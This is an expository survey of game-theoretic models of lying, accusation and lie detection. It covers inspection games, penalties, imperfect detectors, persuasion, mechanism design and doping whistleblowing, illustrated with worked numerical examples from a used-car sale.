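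He uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. The name comes from the castaway who finds a footprint and realises that he is not alone. In his view, the economic theory of crime associated with Gary Becker commits this fallacy when it predicts that higher penalties will reduce crime.

Tsebelis considers a game in which drivers prefer to speed only when the police are absent, and the police prefer to enforce the law only when drivers speed. Call the police's payoffs from enforcing and not enforcing a and b when drivers speed, and c′ and d when they do not. In equilibrium, drivers break the law with probability

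(d − c′)/(a − b + d − c′)

Every term in the formula is a payoff to the police, so the fine for speeding does not appear. A higher fine leaves the amount of speeding unchanged and reduces enforcement. Substituting the bystander's payoffs (a = R, b = 0, c′ = −F and d = 0) into the formula gives F/(R + F), the share of false claims found above.

Small rewards for good behaviour do not reduce lying either. In the accusation game, paying sellers 0.5 for admitting a fault would halve the accusation rate but leave lying at 0.25. A reward above 1 would stop the lying, since no seller would give it up to earn 1 from a lie.

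Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce offences at first, but the police then patrol less and offences rise again. A study that ended before the police adapted could therefore find a deterrent effect that later disappeared.

He argues that the equilibrium is robust because it also appears when players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, or when they switch to whatever has been working better. He applies the same reasoning to regulated firms, economic sanctions and employees. A manager might still want harsh penalties because they allow less frequent monitoring of staff, even if misconduct stays the same. The result does not apply when the penalty is smaller than the gain from the offence, because a seller who still came out ahead after exposure would always lie.

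Tsebelis's evidence is indirect. He quotes a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin, which concluded that research had not rigorously confirmed a deterrent effect. This fits Tsebelis's prediction but supports it only weakly, because studies that could not reliably detect an effect also could not rule one out.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concludes that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. In the accusation game, reducing lying likewise requires changing R, F or c rather than L.

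### An accuser who commits in advance

Tsebelis argues that the police could not sustain a higher rate of enforcement, because if it stopped all speeding, they would no longer have a reason to patrol. But some accusers can commit to a rate of checking in advance, for example by hiring an auditor to examine a fixed share of claims. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the penalty result does not hold when the policy-maker moves first.

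In the accusation game with the original payoffs and no mechanic, a bystander who committed to disputing slightly more than half of all claims would stop every lie. But every dispute would then be against an honest seller, and the bystander would lose about 0.25 per sale. The bystander would do better by disputing slightly less than half of all claims. Every owner of a faulty car could then lie profitably, and the bystander would earn almost 0.75 per sale from catching some of them.

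A victim has a reason to deter lies. Comparing the two commitments shows that a buyer prefers to stop lying altogether when

H × L > R × G

If H = 3, a buyer facing the original payoffs prefers letting sellers lie and collecting compensation from some of them. If L is raised to 3, the buyer prefers to deter lying, and lying falls from 100% to zero.

Raising the reward for accusers can now increase lying. A buyer with H = 5 deters all lies when the reward R is 4, but would let everyone lie when R is 6. The higher reward gives the buyer more reason to dispute any particular lie, but it also makes each lie more valuable to the buyer.

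If a buyer deters all lying by disputing claims without checking them, every accusation is false. The buyer could instead deter lying without accusing anyone by committing to check slightly more than half of all claims. At the mechanic's original price, this would cost about 0.2 per claim. Because the checks would never find a lie, a buyer without a binding commitment would soon be tempted to stop paying for them.

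### When accusers can choose how hard to look

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argue that, even when both sides move at once, the penalty result holds only for small changes in payoffs and a limited set of choices. An investigator can dispute a claim or let it stand, but can also choose how thoroughly to check it.

Suppose that an accuser who puts in effort e discovers a lie with probability e and disputes only proven lies. Effort costs 0.8e², so each additional bit costs more than the last. With R = 4, the accuser's best effort is 2.5 times the share of claims that are false. As before, sellers are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when effort is 0.5. The accuser chooses that effort when one claim in five is false, which corresponds to a lying rate of 0.25.

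If L rises to 3, an effort of 0.25 is enough to make sellers indifferent. Accusers choose this level only when one claim in ten is false, so the lying rate falls to 0.11. The harsher penalty reduces lying because a light investigation takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even when lies are rare. In the original game, the accuser could not reduce the burden of a dispute by putting less effort into it.

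### Estimated payoffs and changing populations

In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) breaks the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components and reconstructs the game from empirical findings. In this version, offending may be affected by harsher punishment and by prevention programmes that offer incentives to people with no criminal history.

The working-paper version of *Does Punishment Matter?* draws mainly on UK research and concludes that harsher punishment is less certain than prevention to reduce offending. Both findings conflict with Tsebelis's predictions, but they depend on payoffs estimated for one justice system, so they are better evidence about that system than about inspection games in general.

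Ishikawa and Fontanari keep the original payoffs but have players imitate each other, as in the coin-toss game. Crime and inspection again cycle endlessly in infinite populations, but in finite populations a strategy eventually dies out.

In finite populations, high penalties tend to eliminate crime, and so do penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime (L near zero). Crime is most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

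When inspectors are very few compared with citizens, the outcome depends on whether the crime rate starts above or below k/r, and not on the penalty or the gain from crime. If it starts below, inspections lose money, so inspectors give them up and everyone becomes a criminal. If it starts above, inspection spreads and crime dies out. In the accusation game, this would mean that a market that starts with few lies could end with every sender lying.

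As in the coin-toss game, these outcomes last only because players cannot return to a strategy that has died out. The model is therefore better evidence that the path to equilibrium matters than that high penalties work.

### Lies that need an accomplice

Some false claims need two people, as when a garage supplies a seller with a fake service record. Spengler's *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (2012) studies such cooperation between a briber and an official. The briber decides whether to pay, the official whether to return the favour, and an inspector whether to inspect. The inspector gains more from exposing a completed deal than from exposing a bribe that brought nothing in return.

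The effect of a penalty depends on who pays it. Suppose that a bribe costs 1, the favour is worth 4 to the briber, and the official feels an obligation worth 1 to return it. Offering a bribe, granting the favour and receiving it each carry a penalty of 2. An inspection gains the inspector 4 if it exposes a completed deal and 1 if it exposes an unreturned bribe, and costs 1 if there was no bribe. Spengler's equations then give these results:

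| Penalties | Chance of a bribe | Chance that the official returns the favour | Chance of a completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 25% | 67% | 17% |
| Granting the favour raised to 4 | 30% | 43% | 13% |
| Offering a bribe raised to 3 | 22% | 83% | 19% |

If the penalty for granting the favour rises, fewer inspections are enough to keep officials indifferent. Fewer inspections would make bribery more attractive, so officials must return favours less often to keep bribers indifferent. A higher penalty for offering a bribe does not change the inspection rate. Bribers are then willing to pay only if officials return favours more reliably, and more deals go through even though there are fewer bribes.

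If the official always cooperates, only the briber and the inspector have a decision to make, and Tsebelis's result holds again. For fake service records, the model supports penalising the garage rather than the seller, but only if garages sometimes take the money without delivering the record.

### When the liar's penalty pays the accuser

Tsebelis's formula contains only the enforcer's payoffs, so a penalty on offenders affects the offence rate only if it also changes those payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* argues that his result is misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. A tax authority that collects the fine, for instance, gains more from catching an evader when the fine is higher.

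The same link exists in the car sale if the arbitrator gives the liar's penalty to the accuser. For a bystander who cannot check, R then equals L, and the lying rate becomes

lying rate = (F/L) × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and G = F = 1, raising L from 4 to 8 cuts the lying rate from 0.25 to 0.125 and the accusation rate from 1/5 to 1/9. Out of 800 sales, the number of honest sellers accused and the number of successful lies each fall from 80 to 44. When R was fixed, a higher L reduced false accusations but allowed more lies to succeed.

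The silencing threshold also rises, because it depends on R. At L = 4, a false-accusation penalty above 4 would stop all disputes, but at L = 8 the penalty would have to exceed 8.

Whistleblower schemes often pay only part of the penalty to the person who reports the offence, which weakens the link. If the accuser received a quarter of L, a penalty of 4 would give R = 1, and every owner of a faulty car could lie without losing money on average. Bringing the lying rate back to 0.25 would take a penalty of 16.

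## Theory: what an unreliable lie detector changes

The mechanic in the accusation game never makes a mistake, but most ways of spotting lies do. Suppose the accuser instead has an alarm, such as a program that analyses the seller's wording, like the AI lie detector researchers have given people in an experiment. The alarm costs nothing to use, and it sounds for a share t of lies and a share f of true claims. Once the accuser knows whether it has sounded, they decide whether to dispute the claim, with no further check. The other numbers are the same as in the basic game: p = 0.5, G = L = 1, R = 4 and F = 1.

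### A good alarm and a weak one

Accusers can now treat flagged claims differently from unflagged ones. Flagged claims consist of a share t of the lies and a share f of the honest claims, so disputing them breaks even when

(1 − p) × (lying rate) × t × R = p × f × F

which gives

lying rate = (F/R) × p/(1 − p) × f/t

For unflagged claims, the last factor is (1 − f)/(1 − t) instead.

Which formula applies depends on the liar's payoffs. As before, lying stops being profitable once accusers dispute a share G/(G + L) of lies, which is one half here. If the detector flags more than half of lies (t > 1/2), accusers can reach that share by disputing only after alarms. If t is below one half, lying remains profitable even if they dispute after every alarm.

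With a good alarm (t = 0.8 and f = 0.2), accusers need to act on only five alarms in eight, because 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. They will ignore the other three only if disputing a flagged claim earns nothing on average, so the lying rate is 0.25 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0625, down from 0.25 without an alarm. The share of honest sellers who are accused falls from 0.5 to 0.2 × 5/8 = 0.125.

Even so, 80% of accusations are false. If one in four owners of faulty cars kept lying, half of all alarms would be correct and a dispute would earn 1.5 on average. Accusers would then act on every alarm, and lying would no longer benefit owners. The lying rate has to be low enough that a dispute earns nothing on average, which means four false accusations for every correct one when R = 4 and F = 1. A better alarm therefore reduces the number of accusations but not the share that are false.

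With a weak alarm, where t = 0.4 and f = 0.2, a lie would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 if accusers disputed only the flagged claims. Every owner of a faulty car would lie, and unflagged claims would then be worth disputing too. In equilibrium, accusers dispute every flagged claim and one unflagged claim in six, which brings the share of lies they dispute to 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. They will dispute some unflagged claims and let others stand only if the lying rate is 0.25 × 0.8/0.6, or 0.33. The share of honest sellers accused is 0.2 + 0.8/6, also 0.33.

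For 800 sales, the averages are:

| | Lies | Correct accusations | False accusations | Lies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Good alarm | 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Weak alarm | 133 | 67 | 133 | 67 |

Lying increases under the weak alarm. The alarm flags 40% of lies but only 20% of honest claims, so lies make up a smaller share of unflagged claims than of all claims. Senders can therefore lie more often before unflagged claims become worth disputing.

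The weak alarm makes accusations more accurate, since only 67% of them are false. Accusers also gain about 133 over the 800 sales, whereas they gain nothing with the good alarm. If a rival dealer could choose which alarm to install, and sellers could see the choice, the dealer would pick the weak one.

### The critical detection rate

Improving the alarm can increase the lying rate. With f fixed at 0.2, raising t from 0.2, where the alarm carries no information, to just under 0.5 increases the lying rate from 0.25 to 0.4. The lying rate drops to 0.1 when t is just above 0.5.

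*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) finds the same kind of threshold in a model of computer networks. A firm has software that raises an alarm when it suspects an intrusion, and the firm can pay an analyst to investigate any user. The threshold is a detection rate equal to the hacker's gain from an intrusion divided by the penalty the hacker can expect from an investigation. Above this rate, the firm investigates only some alarms. Below it, the firm investigates every alarm and some users who set off none. In part of this lower range, hacking increases so much that the firm would be better off without the software.

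The journal version, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005), attributes the benefit to deterrence rather than to better detection. The same holds in the accusation game, since accusers dispute half of all lies with either alarm or with none. But a false alarm in the network model only wastes the analyst's time, and the model has no counterpart to the honest seller who faces an accusation.

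The liar's penalty matters again once there is an alarm. Raising L from 1 to 2 lowers the critical rate to one third, which the weak alarm exceeds. Lying then falls from 0.33 to 0.125, and the share of honest sellers accused falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Cutting L to 0.2 raises the critical rate to 0.83, so even the good alarm is too weak and every owner of a faulty car lies. Tsebelis's result still holds for changes in L that leave t on the same side of the critical rate.

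Making an alarm more sensitive can have the same effect as raising L. Suppose new settings make the weak alarm sound for 60% of lies and 40% of honest claims. The lying rate then halves to 0.17. The share of honest sellers accused stays at one third, even though false alarms double, because accusers stop disputing unflagged claims and ignore one alarm in six.

An alarm can also bring back accusations that F had deterred. When nine cars in ten are sound and F is 1, the good alarm makes disputes worthwhile again and cuts the lying rate from 1 to 0.56, but one honest seller in eight is accused.

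### When a small chance of detection makes everyone honest

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds a lie detector to Crawford and Sobel's model. In this model, a department head asks a finance director for money and wants b more than the project needs. If the head states a false figure, the detector alerts the director with probability q. It never flags a true figure. A head who is caught lying pays no fine, but the director chooses a different grant.

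With b = 0.1, a 5% chance of detection is enough to make every head state the exact need. Suppose the director grants 0 to anyone caught in a false claim of 0.5 or more. A head who needs 0.4 and claims 0.5 gets the ideal grant 95% of the time and nothing the other 5%. The average loss is 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 from stating the true need.

This works because the interests of the two players partly coincide. The head wants a little too much money but would hate to get none, so a small risk of an extreme grant outweighs the small gain from exaggerating. Balbuzanov proves that complete honesty is possible when q lies between

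½ − ½√(1 − 16b²) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)

At b = 0.1, this range runs from about 0.04 to 0.98. At b = 0.2 it narrows to between 0.2 and 0.87, and at b = 0.25 only q = 0.5 is left. When the bias b is above 0.25, no imperfect detector can produce complete honesty.

The upper limit exists because heads can lie in order to get caught. At q = 0.99, if the director grants 0 after the detector flags a claim of 0.1 as false, heads who need nothing will make that claim, since even when caught they do no worse than by telling the truth. If the director grants 1 instead, heads who need 0.9 will claim 0.1 and almost certainly receive their ideal grant.

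Vague claims remove this problem. If heads say something like "at least 0.1" instead of "0.1", a head who needs 0.9 is telling the truth and cannot set off the detector. Complete honesty is then possible at every q above the lower limit.

The equilibrium's weak point is what the director believes after catching a lie. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not restrict that belief, and the director may assume that a head caught claiming 0.5 needs nothing. Balbuzanov shows that no group of heads could break the equilibrium with a new announcement that the director would have reason to believe. But a real director would probably suspect a modest exaggeration and cut the grant only a little, which would deter lying much less.

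Complete honesty also requires a detector that never gives false alarms. If honest figures sometimes set off the detector and nobody lied, every alarm would be false, so the director would have no reason to punish anyone and lying would become safe. The accusation game always has some liars for the same reason.

### When better detection produces more lies

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper models Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to a reporting policy, including how often to lie, and the receiver knows the policy. Its sender and receiver have no common interest, because the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is.

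In their illustration, politicians always want a war, and voters want one only when it is justified. Suppose war is justified in 100 of 300 cases, and voters support it when they think it is at least as likely to be justified as not. Without a detector, politicians call all 100 justified wars good, along with 100 of the 200 unjustified ones. Half of the claims voters hear are therefore true, which is just enough to win their support.

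Now let fact-checkers expose a share q of lies and never flag a true claim:

| Share of lies exposed | Lies | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Politicians tell enough extra lies to replace those that fact-checkers expose. As long as the probability q that a lie is exposed is at most 0.5, voters face 100 true claims and 100 unexposed lies, so neither side's payoff changes. Above 0.5, politicians have no more unjustified wars to lie about, so better detection helps voters.

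When q is above 0.5, politicians also lie about justified wars. At q = 0.6, they call 24% of justified wars bad. If fact-checkers expose such a lie, voters learn that the war is justified. If they don't, voters who know the politician's policy still think the war is as likely to be justified as not, and support it. A politician who mixes messages this way gets a war 62% of the time, compared with 60% from calling every war good.

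In this model, politicians who are caught lying lose only the voters' support, which corresponds to L = 0 in the accusation game. The critical detection rate is then 1, so every imperfect alarm falls below it. Lying increases for much the same reason as under the weak alarm, because a claim that escapes the detector becomes more credible. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a direct penalty for being caught would largely work against their result.

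A low rate of false alarms hurts the sender without helping the receiver. If fact-checkers expose 30% of lies but also flag 10% of true claims, politicians get their war 60% of the time instead of 67%. Voters do no better than with no fact-checking, because the justified wars they reject offset the unjustified wars they avoid.

These results hold under partial commitment, provided it is fairly strong. If the announced policy binds politicians only one time in three, voters do better when fact-checkers expose 24% of lies than when they expose 40%. At the lower rate, politicians cannot make an unflagged claim persuasive, so they call justified wars bad and hope to be exposed. At the higher rate, unflagged claims become persuasive again and voters lose their gain.

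Vague statements make detection useless here, although they made honesty easier in Balbuzanov's model. A politician can describe every justified war, and some unjustified ones, as "either good or bad". This statement is never false, so a committed sender can use it to persuade voters as often as if there were no fact-checkers.

Min and Ederer note that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his presidency despite closer fact-checking. The pattern is consistent with their model, but also with many other explanations, and it is hard to see what would commit a politician to lying at a set rate.

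### When the receiver pays to inspect

In the models above, the receiver does not choose whether to use the detector. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the receiver hears a claim and then decides whether to pay for an inspection. The inspection always correctly shows whether the claim is true, but it does not reveal the actual state. The sender wants the highest action in every state, and neither player can commit in advance.

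Suppose department heads always want more money, whatever the project needs, and an inspection costs the finance director 25/288, or about 0.087. In one equilibrium, heads who need more than 1/2 say so, and heads who need less than 1/4 make the same claim, so a third of these claims are false. Heads in between truthfully say "between 1/4 and 1/2", and the director never inspects that claim.

The director inspects 40% of the high claims, if heads care only about the average grant. The grants are:

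| Claim | Result of inspection | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | true | 3/4 |
| More than 1/2 | false | 1/8 |
| More than 1/2 | not inspected | 13/24 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | not inspected | 3/8 |

A false high claim brings 0.6 × 13/24 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 3/8 on average, the same as the middle claim, so no head gains by switching.

Some heads have to lie or the director would have no reason to inspect. They lie just often enough that an inspection improves the grant by as much as it costs, so the director gains nothing on net from what inspections reveal. The director's gain comes from the middle heads, who don't exaggerate because the director would take them for the lowest type if an inspection exposed them. Sadakane and Tam show that the same is true in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

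An inspection that revealed the true need would be worse for the director, even at the same price. A head who needs 0.4 and is caught claiming 0.8 would still receive 0.4, so every head would exaggerate, having nothing to lose. A less precise inspection leaves the director unsure how far the claim was from the truth, and this uncertainty punishes the liar. A fixed penalty such as L would also punish the liar, even if the director learned the true need.

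Inspection also stops being credible when the director already expects high needs, just as hiring a mechanic is not worthwhile when nearly all cars are sound. At this price, inspection is credible only up to an average need of about 0.9.

### When a detector helps the deceiver

In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study a detector that sometimes misses lies and sometimes flags honest messages, as in the accusation game. But the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, as in the coin-toss game, and faces no penalty for an exposed lie. Pawlick et al. call a detector aggressive if it flags honest messages more often than it misses lies, and conservative if the opposite is true. When the receiver has equal stakes in both states, senders mostly tell the truth under aggressive detectors and mostly lie under conservative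 ones.

Suppose also that both states are equally likely. If the detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of honest messages, the sender lies one time in four. An alarm then leaves the receiver undecided, because 1/4 × 0.9 equals 3/4 × 0.3. If the detector instead flags 70% of lies and 10% of honest messages, the sender lies three times in four, and the receiver is undecided when there is no alarm. The receiver guesses wrong a quarter of the time with either detector, so we can't judge how well the receiver does from how often the sender lies.

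This sender benefits from honesty under an aggressive detector because the sender wants the receiver to reject a true message, and a false alarm can make that happen. A used-car seller does not want true messages rejected, so this result does not apply to the car sale.

Pawlick and Zhu (2017) observed in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* that detection always helps the deceived player in their game but sometimes helps the deceiver too. In their example, a network defender disguises decoy computers (honeypots) as real ones. The attacker wants to enter real systems and avoid decoys, while the defender wants the reverse, because an attacker who enters a decoy reveals their methods to the defender.

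An unreliable lie detector can benefit both the attacker and the defender. In one example, there are four real systems and six decoys, and the attacker loses as much by entering a decoy as by passing up a real system. Without a detector, the attacker stays out of all ten. With one that flags 80% of disguised decoys and 20% of real systems, if the defender makes everything look real, the attacker enters whatever the detector does not flag, on average 3.2 real systems and 1.2 decoys. The defender is better off than without the detector if trapping an attacker is worth more than about 2.7 times the damage from a real intrusion.

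The defender's payoffs do not affect how either side behaves in the mixed equilibria that Pawlick and colleagues derive. A better detector can therefore shift the attacker's mistakes towards the ones the defender values most. Pawlick and colleagues support their claim that the receiver always benefits from a more accurate detector with numerical examples rather than a proof.

An alarm can help liars in the accusation game too. If F rises to 3.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, blind disputes still keep liars' average gain at zero when there is no alarm. With the weak alarm, unflagged claims are no longer worth disputing, so accusers dispute only flagged claims and miss 60% of lies. Every owner of a faulty car then lies and earns 0.2 on average.

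## Theory: rules that penalise both lies and false accusations

In the accusation game, an arbitrator always discovers the truth, so only liars pay L and only false accusers pay F. Many disputes have no such arbitrator. A manufacturer and its customer may both know that a custom-built machine is poor but be unable to prove it in court. Whoever designs the rules for such disputes must make it profitable to accuse a liar and costly to accuse an honest sender, without learning who lied.

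### Letting the accused settle the dispute

In 1988, the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that a suitable sequence of moves can solve this problem in almost any setting. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues give an example in which a seller supplies a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller can both see the value, but a court cannot. They would like to split it equally, at a price of 35 or 10.

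The buyer announces the value and would gain by understating it, so the buyer is the sender here and the seller is the accuser. This accuser already knows whether the claim is true, unlike the one in the car sale. The rules are:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. If the seller accepts the announcement, they trade at 35 or 10.
3. If the seller challenges it, the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party and receives a counter-offer. The price is 25 after "low" and 75 after "high".
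4. If the buyer accepts the counter-offer, the seller receives that price and the buyer's fine as well. If the buyer rejects it, the seller also pays a fine of 25, and the third party destroys the good.

The table gives the buyer's payoff, then the seller's.

| True value | Announcement | No challenge | Challenge, buyer accepts | Challenge, buyer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | "high" | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
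| 70 | "low" | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | "high" | −15, 35 | −80, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | "low" | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision. By then the buyer has lost the fine whether or not they accept, so they accept only if the good is worth more than the price. This happens only when the good is worth 70 and the buyer said "low". A buyer who told the truth refuses, because they would have to pay 25 for a good worth 20, or 75 for a good worth 70.

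The seller can predict this. By challenging a false "low", the seller gets 50 instead of 10. The seller gets −25 instead of 10 by challenging an honest "low", and −25 instead of 35 by challenging "high". The seller therefore challenges only lies.

The buyer can predict that too. If the good is worth 70, the buyer earns 35 by telling the truth, while lying leads to a challenge and earns the buyer only 20. If it is worth 20, the buyer earns 10 by telling the truth and loses 15 by exaggerating. Honesty is best for the buyer in both cases, and no challenge takes place.

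The buyer's response to the counter-offer replaces the arbitrator's verdict. A buyer who lied in effect confesses by accepting, because 25 is a good price for something worth 70. Compared with honest trade, the buyer gains 25 from an unchallenged lie and loses 15 from a challenged one, so G = 25 and L = 15. The seller gains 40 from a correct challenge and loses 35 from a false challenge to "low", so R = 40 and F = 35. Because the seller can see the value, there are no lies or false accusations in equilibrium. If the seller could not see it, these payoffs would lead to a mixed equilibrium with some of both.

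### What the argument needs

An honest buyer who faces a false challenge still pays the fine, without a refund. This doesn't matter in equilibrium, where false challenges never happen, but it matters to a buyer who doubts that the seller is rational. Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer expects the seller to challenge every lie, and to challenge an honest "high" with probability x. The buyer then expects to earn 35 − 60x by being honest and 20 by lying, so lying is better once x exceeds 25%. If the buyer thinks the seller would challenge only 80% of lies, lying is better once x exceeds about 12%. Many buyers had such fears when Aghion and colleagues tested the rules in a laboratory.

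The seller also has to trust the buyer's reasoning. A buyer caught in a lie might reject the counter-offer out of anger, which would cost the buyer 45 and the seller 75. Aghion and colleagues chose these numbers to make revenge expensive, with the buyer losing 60 cents for every dollar the seller loses.

The fine also has to be large compared with what is at stake. A liar pays 25 plus the fine, and an honest buyer pays 35, so the fine must be more than 10. If a house were worth either 700,000 or 200,000 to its buyer and everything else scaled in proportion, the fine would have to exceed 100,000.

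The buyer and seller must also be unable to make a private deal later. After a rejection, the third party destroys a good that the buyer still values. If the buyer and seller could trade it instead, a lying buyer who expected to pay less than 25 in that deal would reject the counter-offer. A challenge would then leave the seller worse off, so the lie would succeed. Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, notes that economists have criticised Moore and Repullo's mechanism for this weakness.

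### How a little uncertainty breaks it

Suppose instead that the buyer and the seller each see a separate signal of the value, and each signal is correct 95% of the time. A buyer with a low signal expects the good to be worth 22.5 on average, so a counter-offer at 25 still looks unattractive.

But the buyer also learns something from a challenge. If everyone were honest, the seller would challenge "low" only after seeing a high signal. A buyer who saw a low signal, said "low" and was then challenged would conclude that one of the two signals was wrong. Each is equally likely to be wrong, so the expected value of the good rises to 45, and the buyer accepts at 25. Sellers with low signals can foresee this and earn 50 instead of 10 by challenging an honest buyer, so universal honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

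The same reasoning applies if the signals are correct 99% of the time, because two conflicting signals are still equally likely to be wrong. Sellers abuse the rule less often when there is less noise. With 5% noise, there is an equilibrium in which buyers report their signals honestly, but sellers challenge about 43% of "low" announcements even when their own signal is low. Buyers accept 7 in 15 of the counter-offers. With 1% noise, sellers make such challenges only about 8% of the time.

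Aghion and colleagues find two other equilibria. In one, buyers lie because sellers expect them to reject every challenge. In the other, buyers always announce "high" because sellers would challenge any "low", so buyers pay 35 even when the good is probably poor. Aghion and colleagues consider both less plausible because they depend on odd beliefs about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. Even so, with a small amount of noise, the rules no longer guarantee the truth.

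### Replacing one large fine with many small ones

Sun's thesis describes a way to avoid large fines when the players know each other's preferences but the designer does not. The method splits the decision into many small parts. In each of K rounds, every player reports everyone's preferences, and the round determines only 1/K of the outcome. In another round, each player reports only their own preferences.

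The last round allows accusations. Players take turns, and each may dispute a neighbour's report by naming different preferences. The accused then chooses between two options that differ very slightly. People with the preferences the accused reported would like one option better, and people with the preferences the accuser named would like the other better. For some small sum e, the payments are:

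- The accused loses 2e, whatever they choose.
- The accuser gains e if the choice supports the accusation and loses 3e if it supports the original report.
- The last player to contradict the players' reports about themselves in the first K rounds loses e.

As in Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the accused player's choice determines who was right. The payments can be small because a lie in one round changes only a small part of the outcome. If K is large enough, that lie gains less than e, so no player wants to be the last to lie. Nobody therefore lies in the last of the K rounds. The round before it then becomes the last chance to lie, and the same reasoning applies there and in every earlier round.

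Small payments require a long game. In the sale above, the two prices differ by 25. To keep every fine below 1, e would have to be less than 1/6, and the game would need more than 150 rounds. Sun accepts that this makes the game's simplicity debatable. The players must also trust each other's reasoning through every round, instead of through just two further moves.

### Reporting at the same time

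Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, developed a different solution called Simultaneous Report mechanisms. These have only two stages and can produce any outcome the designer assigns to the true state. Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms still work when the players have slightly incomplete information, which causes Moore and Repullo's to fail.

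The proof also assumes less about how people reason than backward induction does. Players must expect rational behaviour from each other at the start, but after an unexpected move they may believe anything. Backward induction requires them to keep expecting rational behaviour even after a move that no rational player would have made.

A simple game for the same sale illustrates how simultaneous reports can help, though its rules are much less general than the mechanisms of Chen and colleagues. The buyer and the seller each report 70 or 20 without seeing the other's report. If they agree, they trade at half the reported value. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 50 and then decides whether to buy the good at 25. The seller gains 50 if this decision fits the seller's report (buying fits 70, declining fits 20) and loses 50 if it doesn't.

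A buyer who knows the value buys at 25 only if the good is worth 70. The seller's payoffs are therefore:

| True value | Seller's report | Buyer reports 70 | Buyer reports 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 35 | 75 |
| 70 | 20 | −25 | 10 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | −50 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The seller earns more by reporting honestly, whatever the good is worth and whatever the buyer says. The buyer can therefore expect the seller to be honest. When the good is worth 70, the buyer earns 35 by telling the truth and loses 5 by lying. When it is worth 20, the buyer earns 10 by telling the truth and loses 50 by lying.

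Honesty is still best for both the buyer and the seller if the buyer knows the good's value and the seller's signal is right only 90% of the time. The dispute no longer changes the buyer's mind about the good, because the buyer already knows its value.

If the buyer is unsure too, a disagreement would suggest that the good might be worth 70 after all, so a seller with a low signal could again report 70 and expect the buyer to pay 25. Sun proves a similar result for a two-stage mechanism, whose robustness to noise also applies to cases in which players know their own values. This assumption seems reasonable for a buyer's own tastes, but less so for the hidden condition of a used car.

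### When the accuser is a fellow cheat

All these rules rely on an accuser who can see the truth. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) studies an accuser who has to infer it. Two athletes compete for a prize, and each can secretly take a banned drug. A doped athlete always beats a clean one, and if both make the same choice, either may win. A tester can pay to examine the winner. An athlete who dopes but competes as clean in effect makes a false claim, which the test can expose.

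Without accusations, this is an inspection game, so the punishment has no more effect on doping than Tsebelis's fines had on speeding.

The loser can now accuse the winner, receiving a small reward if the test confirms the accusation and paying a penalty if it doesn't. A doped loser knows that the winner also doped, because a clean rival could not have won, but a clean loser cannot tell whether the winner doped or was simply better. With the right reward and penalty, only doped losers accuse, and the tester examines the winner only after an accusation.

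For two equally good athletes, with all payments measured in units of the prize,

doping rate = 1/(1 − reward + punishment)

The punishment now reduces doping. An athlete's risk of being tested depends on whether the rival has doped and can therefore accuse, so each athlete's doping rate has to keep the other athlete, rather than the tester, indifferent.

Suppose a test costs 36% of what the tester gains from catching someone. Let the reward be 0.1, the penalty for a false accusation 0.5 and the punishment for doping 9.1. Berentsen and colleagues' formulas then give these averages for 1,000 contests:

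| | Athletes who dope | Doped winners | Tests | Doped winners caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester decides alone | 20% | 360 | 55 | 20 |
| Loser can accuse | 10% | 190 | 10 | 10 |

Doping halves, the number of tests falls by more than four-fifths, and every accusation is correct. But the scheme deters doping through accusations that doped athletes make against each other, and it does not help the clean athletes who still lose to dopers. In 180 contests a clean athlete loses to a doped one and says nothing. For a clean loser, the probability that the winner doped is only 2/11, so an accusation would be worth making only if the reward were more than 4.5 times the penalty.

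The tester also has to leave the winner unexamined when the loser stays silent. This requires a punishment severe enough to keep doping rare, because if doping were common, the tester would want to examine those winners as well. In this example, the punishment has to be more than about 3.7 times the prize.

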